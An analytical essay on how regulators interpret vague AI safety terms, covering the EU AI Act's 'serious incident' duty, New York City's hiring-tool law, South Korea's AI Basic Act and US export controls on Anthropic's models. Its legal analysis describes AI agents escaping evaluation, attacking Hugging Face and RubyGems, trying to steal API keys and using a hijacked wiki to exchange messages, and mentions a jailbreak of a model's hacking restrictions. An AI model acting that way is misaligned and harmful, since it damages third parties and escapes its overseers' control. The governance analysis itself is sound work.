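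Under the Commission's guidelines, a provider can try to rebut the presumption, but it has to supply the evidence, such as benchmark results showing that the model is well behind the leaders. It can't argue that its safeguards have made the risk small, because the Commission considers that such a model still poses a systemic risk, which the provider has to keep managing. The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. Since the Commission doesn't regard "most advanced" as a fixed level, a model that was at the frontier in 2024 might no longer qualify in 2026, even though its training computation is the same. The Commission can also change the threshold by delegated act, whereas California's legislature would have to amend SB 53 to change its threshold.

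### How the Code was drafted

The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of the code of practice, which took nine months, according to their statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The AI researcher Matthias Samwald, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake chaired the safety chapter. One of the vice-chairs, Marta Ziosi, later led the Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53. Nearly a thousand participants from companies, universities, campaign groups and governments could comment on the drafts. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes separate working groups on assessing systemic risk, mitigating it technically and governing it within companies. The chairs published the final text on 10 July 2025, about two months after the act's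 deadline.

The code's list of systemic risks changed during drafting. The November 2024 first draft named six: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; automated AI research; manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. By the third draft, in March 2025, signatories had to assess only four. Automated AI research had lost its separate entry, and discrimination had moved to a list of further risks for companies to consider. Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the act protested that a voluntary code was narrowing a law that elected legislators had agreed on.

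The chairs had a textual argument for the change. Under the act, a systemic risk must be specific to the most capable models, and much weaker models can discriminate too. The chairs' critics also had a textual argument, since the act's definition lists fundamental rights among the things a systemic risk may affect.

The final text partly returns to the earlier approach. It keeps four mandatory risks, but signatories must also list other possible risks, including risks to fundamental rights, and draw on examples such as discrimination and loss of privacy. A signatory therefore can't leave discrimination out of its analysis, though it is the first to judge whether the risk from its own model is systemic. Automated AI research remains in the text as a capability that may give rise to risk.

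The drafters also dropped numerical performance targets. According to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the March text contained no "KPIs" (key performance indicators) and none should be expected in the final version. Without numerical targets, more depends on words such as "appropriate". The March draft also had 16 commitments for providers of the most powerful models, while the final version has ten. The lower count doesn't prove the Code became weaker, because the drafters merged some commitments.

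In April 2025 two groups that monitor lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that the large model providers had privileged access to the drafting process. The providers attended dedicated workshops with the chairs, while most other participants were limited to written comments and large online meetings. Defenders of the process reasonably answered that the act expressly allows the Commission to invite providers to help draw up codes, that only providers know whether some measures are practicable, and that independent experts rather than companies wrote the text.

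The change on discrimination is consistent with industry pressure, although nobody can tell from the published drafts who caused it. But companies didn't get everything they wanted. On incident reporting, the final Code commits signatories to more than the plain words of the act require. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, but Meta refused, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the act.

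### What counts as a serious incident

Article 55 of the act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report "serious incidents" "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises those providers. Article 3(49) defines the term only for AI systems, which the act distinguishes from models. A model becomes part of a system once somebody adds an interface and other software. On the most literal reading, the definition therefore excludes anything a model does on its own.

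Few lawyers would stop there, because the duty in Article 55 would then have little effect. The easiest repair is to read "model" where the definition says "system". An incident would then be serious if it led, directly or indirectly, to one of four outcomes:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health,
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure,
- an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights,
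- serious harm to property or the environment.

A cyberattack may produce none of these. Suppose an agent breaks into a software company and copies its passwords. Its servers keep working and it loses no data, but it spends €3 million on investigators and new security keys. The company has lost money, yet it is hard to identify any property that the agent harmed.

The Commission's draft guidance on Article 73, which requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, offers some support for a narrow view of property. Taylor Wessing (2025) reports that the draft judges harm to property partly by how permanent the damage is, and the software company in the example can repair almost everything. The European Commission (2025) notes that the draft does not cover the separate duty in Article 55, so it is an analogy at most.

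The EU's Product Liability Directive of 2024 also suggests that "property" alone might not cover data, because it lists the destruction or corruption of data separately from damage to property. But the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects property, and the Court of Justice has read that right to include intangible assets. If the agent copied personal data, the company's lawyers could also consider the outcome on fundamental rights, since data protection is one of them. None of this gives a provider a quick answer. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act*, an early academic commentary, asked how anyone could uniformly assess when an incident becomes serious.

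### How the Commission and the Code added cyberattacks

In paragraph 103 of its guidelines, the European Commission adds a fifth kind of event, serious cybersecurity breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure". These include cyberattacks and the copying of a model's parameters by outsiders or by the model itself. The AI Office considers that the duty covers such breaches because they are relevant to two other duties in Article 55, to mitigate systemic risks and to keep the model secure.

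The paragraph is itself ambiguous, because a "cyberattack" related to a model could mean an attack on the model, an attack by it, or either. The mention of models copying themselves suggests the Commission was thinking of what models do as well as what happens to them. But the words "or its physical infrastructure" suggest it was thinking mainly of the developer's own computers.

Measure 9.3 of the Code is clearer, because it asks whether the "involvement" of a signatory's model led to the event. It also sets deadlines, which run from when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved:

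| Event | Deadline for first report | In the act's own definition? |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Yes |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | No |
| Death of a person | 10 days | Yes |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | Yes |

A signatory that wanted to avoid the second row could cite the Code's glossary, under which the act's definition "shall prevail" over any competing interpretation when the Code uses a term defined in Article 3 of the act. Article 3's definition of "serious incident" doesn't mention cybersecurity, so on this argument a cybersecurity breach needs reporting only if it also leads to one of the four outcomes.

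The argument is clever but probably wrong about the Code. It would leave the five-day deadline with almost no effect, and another clause calls for interpreting the Code by its purpose and in line with the AI Office's guidance. The argument is much stronger when applied to the act. The chairs could write a promise for signatories, but neither they nor the Commission could amend Article 3(49), and a judge doesn't have to accept their view of it.

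### The Hugging Face report

OpenAI might not have had to report the attack on Hugging Face to the AI Office if only the act's four outcomes counted. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, describe the monetary harm as limited, and nobody was physically injured. Under the Code, however, the attack looks like a clear case of a serious cybersecurity breach involving a signatory's models.

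However "serious" is interpreted, the act doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a model reaches the market. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the attack therefore probably fell outside the reporting duty, as it arose in an internal evaluation of an unreleased model. Küsters calls the gap structural because developers run their most demanding tests before release.

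The Commission could draw two replies from its guidelines. First, a model's life begins at the start of its main training run, and providers are expected to manage systemic risk throughout that life. Second, everything a provider later develops from that run counts as the same model. If OpenAI built its unreleased model on the same training run as a model already on sale in the EU, the Commission could say that the model was on the market when the attack took place. The second reply fails if OpenAI trained the model separately. OpenAI hasn't published enough about the model's origins for outsiders to tell.

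The exemption is even harder to claim for the agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, because anything they did after its public release involved a model already on the market. It also doesn't cover testing in "real world conditions". That phrase probably refers to planned trials, but a lawyer for the Commission could argue that it covers a test once the agents are inside another company's servers.

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI filed a report, but that doesn't settle whether the law required one. According to act legal's page *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission does not consider a report an admission of wrongdoing, so a company can file one out of caution without accepting that it had to.

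### The RubyGems incident

On 11 September 2026, security researchers alleged that OpenAI agents had also attacked RubyGems, a public code registry for the programming language Ruby. Reuters' *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say* (2026) places the attack two months before the one on Hugging Face. *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports the researchers' claim that agents flooded the registry with 2,000 packages and tried to steal API keys, which are credentials that let software use a service.

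OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information. It could not confirm they had tried to exploit security flaws. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that a Commission spokesperson had confirmed by 18 September that OpenAI had filed no formal incident report, although the AI Office knew of the matter and was in contact with the company. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading the reporting duty fairly narrowly.

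A narrow reading would explain OpenAI's silence, since a flood of unwanted packages and an attempted theft are hardly serious harm to property. But OpenAI could have stayed silent even under the Code's wider reading. The Code distinguishes serious incidents from "near misses", in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. Signatories must consider near misses when they reassess a model's risks, but they don't have to report each one separately. If the agents looked for keys and got none, OpenAI could call the episode a near miss.

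OpenAI's statement that it couldn't confirm the allegations is a weaker defence, because Measure 9.3 requires a signatory to report once it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused a serious breach. If OpenAI first had grounds to suspect this when the researchers published, its five-day reporting period ended on 16 September. If its staff had known since May, the deadline passed long before then. Either way, the outcome depends on whether there was a serious breach, and the researchers and OpenAI disagree about both what happened and what the term means.

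Reports conflict on whether OpenAI reported a third case, in which its agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it to exchange messages. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* cites Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier as confirming a report on the incident, but gives no date. Euractiv wrote later in September that OpenAI had not reported it. If OpenAI did file a report, it interpreted the reporting duty more broadly than its silence on RubyGems suggests, because exchanging messages on an abandoned website is much further from any of the act's four outcomes than trying to steal credentials is.

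### How the EU courts would approach the question

The Court of Justice interprets a provision by its wording, its context and the aims of the law it belongs to. It also prefers a reading that gives the provision practical effect, a principle EU lawyers call *effet utile*. American judges, by comparison, now tend to start with the text and often stop there. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) applies the EU method of literal, systematic and purposive interpretation to the Code's commitment on who within a company manages risk, even though the Code is voluntary.

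Reading the Act in light of its purpose favours the Commission's interpretation of "serious incident". The AI Office can hardly judge whether a provider keeps its models secure if the provider doesn't have to report that one of them escaped and attacked another company. A judge also has to adapt the definition to make it fit models, and including serious breaches would extend that adaptation.

Adding a fifth outcome is a large step, however, because it enlarges the duty, whereas changing "system" to "model" corrects a mismatch. The same paragraph of Article 55 requires cybersecurity, so the legislators had it in mind, yet they left it out of the definition of an incident. EU courts don't use a law's purpose to override clear words, and they expect rules that carry fines to be foreseeable. The guidelines don't bind anyone, but they help the Commission on foreseeability because providers have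 known since July 2025 how it reads the duty.

The Court would probably be more willing to accept the Commission's reading for stolen model weights than for an attack on a third party. Theft of the weights is direct evidence about the provider's cybersecurity, which Article 55 expressly regulates. An attack on a third party is connected to Article 55 mainly through the duty to mitigate "systemic risk", which is another vague term.

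A 2023 judgment on data protection suggests how the Court might treat "appropriate". Hackers had stolen millions of people's personal data from Bulgaria's tax agency, which EU law required to have "appropriate" security measures. The Court held that the breach alone did not prove the measures inappropriate. National judges had to examine the measures, and the agency had to prove they were appropriate. If the Court took the same approach to the AI Act, a model's escape wouldn't automatically show that its provider had broken the law, but the provider would need good records of what it did to prevent it.

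### Standards and the Digital Omnibus

For high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses creditworthiness, the act relies more on harmonised standards than on a code. In 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards on subjects including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. They missed the original deadline of April 2025. The first draft standard, on quality management, went out for public comment in October 2025. That month the two bodies also adopted faster procedures, aiming to finish the main standards by the end of 2026. The request covers high-risk systems, so these standards won't define a serious incident for a general-purpose model.

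The legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius predicted in 2021 that the real rules under the act would be made in standardisation. If so, it matters who writes the standards. Corporate Europe Observatory reported in January 2025 that about 55% of the 143 members of the responsible committee came from companies or consultancies. Defenders of the system can reply that national standards bodies choose the delegates, that the EU funds consumer groups and trade unions to take part, and that a standard gives no presumption of compliance until the Commission accepts it. Engineers from industry are also the people most likely to know how to measure a system's accuracy. But they have no special authority on how much discrimination is acceptable, and in writing a standard on risk management or data quality they can easily decide part of that question too.

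The delay to the standards led to a delay in the law. The Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law that the Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the main duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It moves those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The Commission first wanted the duties to start once it found that standards and other support were ready, or on these dates at the latest. Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates, which spared companies from guessing when the Commission would make that finding.

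Companies also have to know whether their systems are high-risk. In March 2023 the appliedAI Institute for Europe, a German organisation that promotes AI in business, tried to classify 106 AI uses under the draft act, in company functions such as marketing, production and human resources. It rated 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, and could not clearly classify nearly 40%. The share of high-risk uses in the sample could therefore have been between 18% and 58%, whereas the Commission had expected 5% to 15% across the market.

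The study shows that informed readers had real difficulty with the draft, but the uses were not a random sample, and an organisation that works with companies adopting AI has some interest in showing that the law is hard to apply. More importantly, legislators later changed the text. Under the final act, a listed use is not high-risk if it poses no "significant risk of harm", for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task. An HR tool that sorts incoming CVs by file type would probably now be exempt. A tool that ranks the applicants would still be high-risk, because the act always treats profiling people in a listed use as high-risk.

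The exemption therefore makes some cases clearer but adds a new vague test for others. The act required the Commission to publish guidelines by 2 February 2026 with practical examples of systems that are and aren't high-risk, but the Commission missed that deadline. Its February 2025 guidelines covered prohibited practices and the definition of an AI system. They can help a company show that simple software isn't AI, but they don't explain which AI systems are high-risk. The 40% figure thus applies to the 2023 draft, not the current law.

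### The first enforcement test

The Digital Omnibus didn't postpone the duties on general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025. On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce them. It can demand information, evaluate models, require providers to reduce risks or withdraw a model from the market, and fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

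By mid-October the AI Office had sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, one of whose models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of a Euronews report, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was assessing the replies on 6 December and could open formal investigations that month.

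Such an investigation might still leave "serious incident" undefined. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. The Commission could base a case on those subjects alone. The act also lets a provider offer commitments, and the Commission can make them binding and close the case. The courts would interpret "serious incident" only if the Commission relied on the term in a decision and the provider challenged that decision.

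## What changes when an agency reads a law narrowly, broadly or not at all?

No company has yet forced the AI Office to defend its reading of "serious incident". Agencies elsewhere have already interpreted similarly unclear words, and outsiders can partly measure the effects. New York City's consumer agency defined hiring software so narrowly that employers can often decide for themselves whether the law applies. South Korea's government added conditions to a safety duty that the legislature had tied only to computing power. The US Commerce Department read "export" broadly enough to take two AI models off the market worldwide.

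### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, enacted in 2021, concerns bias in hiring rather than catastrophic risk, but it has been in force long enough for researchers to study its effects. Employers that use an "automated employment decision tool" must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, and must publish the results and tell candidates about the tool, as DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains. The law covers software that produces a score, classification or recommendation, but only if the employer uses it "to substantially assist or replace" human discretion.

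It is unclear from the phrase "substantially assist" alone whether the law covers a tool whose score a recruiter glances at before reading a CV. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection defined the phrase in a rule it adopted in April 2023. Under the rule, a tool counts if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached some other way. An earlier draft also counted tools whose scores were used to "modify" such a conclusion, but the department dropped that word.

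| How an employer uses a score | Does the rule cover it? |
|---|---|
| Software rejects everyone who scores below 60, and nobody reads their applications | Yes, the employer relies on the score alone |
| The score counts for 40%, an interview for 30% and references for 30% | Yes, the score outweighs each of the others |
| The score, the interview and the references count for a third each | No |
| A recruiter rejects a candidate, and a manager reverses this because of a high score | Yes, the score overrules a person |
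| A recruiter sees the score and decides without fixed weights | It depends on how the employer describes the decision |

The rule covers a score worth 34% of the decision if two other criteria count for 33% each but, oddly, not a score worth 49% if an interview counts for 51%. In ordinary English, somebody who does 49% of a job has substantially assisted with it, so the department came closer to defining "predominantly". In the department's defence, the council's word "substantially" has to exclude something, and an employer that uses fixed weights can check whether the rule applies with simple arithmetic. But many recruiters don't use fixed weights, so their employer can say that human judgment counted most, which is hard to disprove.

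The rule also leaves out software that searches for promising people who haven't applied for a particular job. But the final version widened the range of statistical techniques that count, so the rule wasn't narrow in every respect. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) uses the law as a case study and finds that the 2023 rules specify what an audit must report and which data it should use, but let auditors decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

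### Separating the definition from the enforcement

Wright, Muenster and colleagues examined the law's early results in *Null Compliance* (2024). They had 155 student investigators check 391 employers, looking for audits and notices as a job applicant would. The students found audits from 18 employers, fewer than 5%, and notices from 13.

The study's title refers to the difficulty of interpreting the other 373 employers. An employer may have posted no audit because it was breaking the law, because it didn't use such software, or because it used the software but concluded that the definition didn't cover it. An outsider can't tell which reason applies, so a missing audit doesn't prove a violation.

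The 18 audits the students found are consistent with either a narrow definition or weak enforcement. Suppose that 235 of the 391 employers scored applicants with software (the true number is unknown). If the definition covered only 23 of them, then 18 complied and five broke the law, and the narrow definition explains nearly all the missing audits. If it covered 180, then 162 broke the law, and the main problem was enforcement.

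The audits they did find were mostly favourable. Auditors calculate an impact ratio by dividing one group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group. If a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.75. American regulators commonly treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, and nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been that fair, but an employer with a bad result also had a reason to decide that the law didn't apply to it, because publishing the result could lead to a discrimination suit.

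State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli called enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law "ineffective" in a December 2025 audit, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found 17 potential violations, as RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports.

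*NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* suggests that the companies had all posted audits. If so, they had presumably accepted that the law covered them, and the department's failure to spot their mistakes had little to do with the definition. But the Comptroller's newsletter, reprinted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), says the department struggled most with employers that hadn't disclosed their use of AI or posted audits, so some of the 17 may involve the same uncertainty as the 373 employers in the earlier study.

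The department relied largely on complaints and received two in two years. Applicants rarely know that software has scored them, so they are unlikely to complain about it. Those who did call the city might not have reached the right place, since only three of the auditors' 12 test calls did.

More inspections would catch defective audits, but they wouldn't bring the 49% score within the law. A wider definition would have done little for applicants while the department waited for complaints. The narrow definition also made enforcement harder, because an inspector can see from a website that an audit is missing but needs the employer's records to learn how much weight a score carried. The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including more proactive reviews. It could find out which explanation is closer to the truth by asking a random sample of silent employers how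 they use scores.

### South Korea's extra conditions

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, together with an enforcement decree that fills in its details. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that the country was the first to set safety requirements for frontier AI. However, the EU had applied similar duties since August 2025. Operators of "high-performance" systems may have to manage risks throughout a system's life, protect users and report to the government, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026).

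The act applies these duties to systems trained with more computation than a level the government sets by decree. The government chose 10^26 operations, the same threshold as California's and ten times the EU's. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* describes two further conditions, although the act appears to let the government set only the computation level. The system must use cutting-edge technology, and its risks must be capable of significantly affecting users' safety and fundamental rights.

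South Korea's two conditions may matter more than its numerical threshold. The duties apply to a company above the threshold only if its system is cutting-edge and its risks are significant, so the company can argue that either condition is not met. This in effect adds two standards to the legislature's rule. In the EU, a provider above the threshold has to rebut the presumption against it.

A good argument for the extra conditions is that the risk condition would exclude a model that meets the computing threshold but threatens nobody, such as a weather-forecasting model trained with 10^26 operations. The government has also tried to make the conditions less vague. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes a draft notice that adds risk-based criteria to the computing threshold and sets out how to assess risks and handle incidents.

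When the act took effect, the Korean press reported that, in the science ministry's view, no model in service in Korea or abroad met the criteria. Computing power alone doesn't seem to explain this, because the research group Epoch AI had already estimated that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations to train, five times the threshold. The ministry may not have relied on outside estimates, which developers rarely confirm, or it may have thought that such models failed one of the other conditions. The conclusion could well be different for the models of late 2026, many of which are far more capable.

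A developer that wrongly decides it is exempt faces little risk for now. The government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines, and the maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000. The minister can also order a company to suspend or correct a violation, which is a more serious threat, but officials would first have to conclude that the system met all three conditions.

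### How access to a model became an export

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave agencies 60 days to design a "voluntary framework" for the most capable models. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), lets developers offer the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before they give it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using a classified benchmark of their cyber capabilities. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement.

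A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version with fewer restrictions, to selected users. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

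In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls this a "stark contradiction" of the executive order, but it doesn't contradict the order's text. Section 3(c) limits the powers agencies can claim under section 3, and another section preserves whatever powers they have under other laws. The disclaimer therefore didn't restrain an agency that could rely on a different statute. Developers could still reasonably have read it as a promise that they could release a model without permission.

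Commerce relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other, a regulation, lets officials privately tell a company that it needs a licence because of an "unacceptable risk" of diversion to military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. "Unacceptable risk" is about as vague as the "unreasonable risk" in California's SB 1047, but Commerce could apply it without first persuading a judge.

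It was harder to tell whether Anthropic had exported anything. Fable 5's users send it text and receive answers, but never obtain the model's weights or source code. Commerce had said in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export if it transfers no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access because, according to Lawfare, the controls hadn't traditionally covered it. The bill suggests that the House saw a gap in the existing controls, though legislators sometimes confirm a power that an agency already has.

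Commerce's best argument that access counts as an export is probably based on distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the replies. If a rival with enough access can copy a model's abilities, giving it that access resembles transferring technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument unconvincing because the regulations already deal with a similar case. Giving a foreigner in the United States object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, doesn't count as an export, even though a programmer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The essay also notes that Commerce's 2016 rule excluded merely "potential access" to technology.

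The order's scope is also hard to match to its legal basis. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials factual grounds to worry about foreign military intelligence. But the regulation concerns users in particular countries, while the order covered every foreign national. The first company to sue was a legal technology business that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada.

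### The government's case

Officials said they imposed the export controls because the models' safeguards had failed and Anthropic would not take the problem seriously. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's restrictions on hacking. Officials believed that the method unlocked the full cyber abilities of the more powerful model, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A senior White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* adds that the government was also worried about access to Mythos by a group linked to China.

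Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, defended the decision before a House committee on 14 July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive. He also said such letters don't need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

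That defence fits the military-intelligence regulation better than the 2018 act. The act provides interim controls for technologies identified through a continuing interagency process, and Commerce has not shown publicly that this process identified models like Fable 5. The officials' argument from urgency is stronger, because if a public model could help a hostile government attack American networks, waiting months for a new regulation would have been hard to justify.

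Anthropic disputed that the danger was that great. It wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the demonstration it saw had found only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". According to CIO Dive, Anthropic later said that government researchers had tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The officials could still be right, because a strong safeguard can have one dangerous hole, but the secrecy prevents outsiders from comparing the two assessments.

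### Licensing without a licensing law

Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that, in return, the company promised to give federal authorities early access to future models and to assign research teams to the government's concerns. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed, according to Cybersecurity News (2026).

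The order also affected OpenAI, which hadn't received an order itself. On 26 June, at the government's request, the company limited its release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had planned to open access to everyone. OpenAI released the model more widely about two weeks later, after the administration approved it.

The Center for American Progress argues that these steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step creates one. OpenAI may have complied because it wanted to cooperate, so its compliance is weak evidence by itself. Kessler's testimony is stronger evidence. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer come forward voluntarily, he answered that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A voluntary programme backed by that threat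 works much like a licence, at least for a company that can't go three weeks without its main product.

It also lacks the published criteria, deadline for decisions and right of appeal that a licensing statute would normally contain. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that the public still didn't know which models the framework covered, who had access to it, or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, is suing for information about the framework, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026).

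A developer that wants to comply is therefore worse off than an employer in New York, which has an odd definition but can read it and argue about it.

### Two safety institutes change their names

Governments can also change what an agency does about safety without reinterpreting any statute. No statute created the US AI Safety Institute or its British counterpart, so either government could redefine its institute's mission by announcement.

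Britain moved first, in February 2025, when the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and set up a team with the Home Office to study criminal uses of AI. Kyle said the institute's work would not change, and much of it did continue, including tests of advanced models and research on whether AI systems will act as their developers intend. In its June 2026 statement, Anthropic named the institute among those that had tested Fable 5's safeguards before its release.

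In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the U.S. AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reports that the new center would focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and on foreign influence through adversaries' AI systems.

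"Demonstrable" is itself vague. Researchers can demonstrate that a model writes working attack code, but it's less clear what would demonstrate a risk of losing control of a future model before anyone has lost control of one. A strict reading would exclude work on that risk, while a looser one would accept evidence from experiments.

FedScoop judged the center's main role to be "more or less the same" after the name change, since it would still evaluate the capabilities and vulnerabilities of AI systems. It stayed within the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Anthropic and OpenAI had volunteered their models for testing since 2024, and more leading developers joined them in 2026, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. Work on fairness was the clearest loss. In March 2025 Wired reported that the institute had removed "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from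 the skills it asked of its research partners and added a request to reduce "ideological bias".

A year after the renaming, Lutnick signed the letter that took Fable 5 off the market. Kessler told Congress that the renamed center was responsible for the technical assessment behind such decisions. So a center that no longer had "safety" in its name was involved in one of the strongest safety interventions any government had made against an AI model. An agency's name doesn't reliably show how much it will do about catastrophic misuse, though both renamings were a fair sign of declining interest in bias.

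### Staff, deadlines and political control

The export-control bureau read its powers broadly even though it was understaffed. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026) told Congress that his enforcement staff had more cases than they could handle. He asked to raise their budget from $122 million to $301 million and their positions from 299 to 669. The bureau could still act against Anthropic because sending a letter to one company takes few people. New York's department, by contrast, would have to examine the hiring practices of thousands of employers, so its narrow definition and its passivity both saved it work.

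More money would help the department only up to a point. It had already paid someone to review the 32 companies and still missed most of the potential violations, which suggests that its staff needed training and written procedures as well as more people. Kessler's request included 38 positions and $11.7 million to add engineers and other technical experts to the bureau's licensing side. Those experts might improve the bureau's decisions more than the much larger increase in enforcement staff would.

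Deadlines had mixed effects. South Korea's decree took effect on the same day as the act, so companies knew the computing threshold from the start. New York's department postponed enforcement from January to July 2023 while it rewrote its rule, which left applicants unprotected for six more months but gave employers a final text. The American executive order gave agencies 60 days to design a framework but didn't require them to publish it. Commerce imposed its controls on the tenth day, before the framework was due.

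Political control was tightest in the American case. Quartz (2026) reports that President Trump personally authorised the restriction on Anthropic. A president can act quickly this way and can be held responsible for the result, but he can also favour or punish particular companies. The Center for American Progress warns that an administration could secretly give one political party early access to a new model and refuse the other, but it offers no evidence that this has happened. The risk comes from the lack of published criteria. Such criteria would at least let outsiders notice unequal treatment, as the European Commission's published guidelines do. California took a different precaution and removed the attorney general's power to revise a key definition in SB 53.

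New York's experience shows the value of a critic the agency doesn't control. DiNapoli holds a separately elected state office, and his staff could repeat the city's reviews and publish how their results differed. Congress has had less success with the Commerce Department. On 18 June four representatives, two from each party, asked the department for its legal authority, technical evaluations and criteria, according to *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, 2026). *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026) reports that a member asked Kessler at the July hearing whether the administration would issue public, industry-wide rules for evaluating frontier models. He replied, "I think that's going to happen." The framework was still secret three months later.

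## What do companies do while the meaning is unsettled?

Companies have to act on a safety law from the day it takes effect, usually before any agency or court has explained its vague terms. OpenAI was acting on one such term, "serious incident", when it filed no formal report on the RubyGems allegations. A company's lawyers and engineers therefore often produce the first working interpretation of a phrase. If nobody challenges it, officials and judges may later accept it as the normal one.

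### Edelman's theory of symbolic compliance

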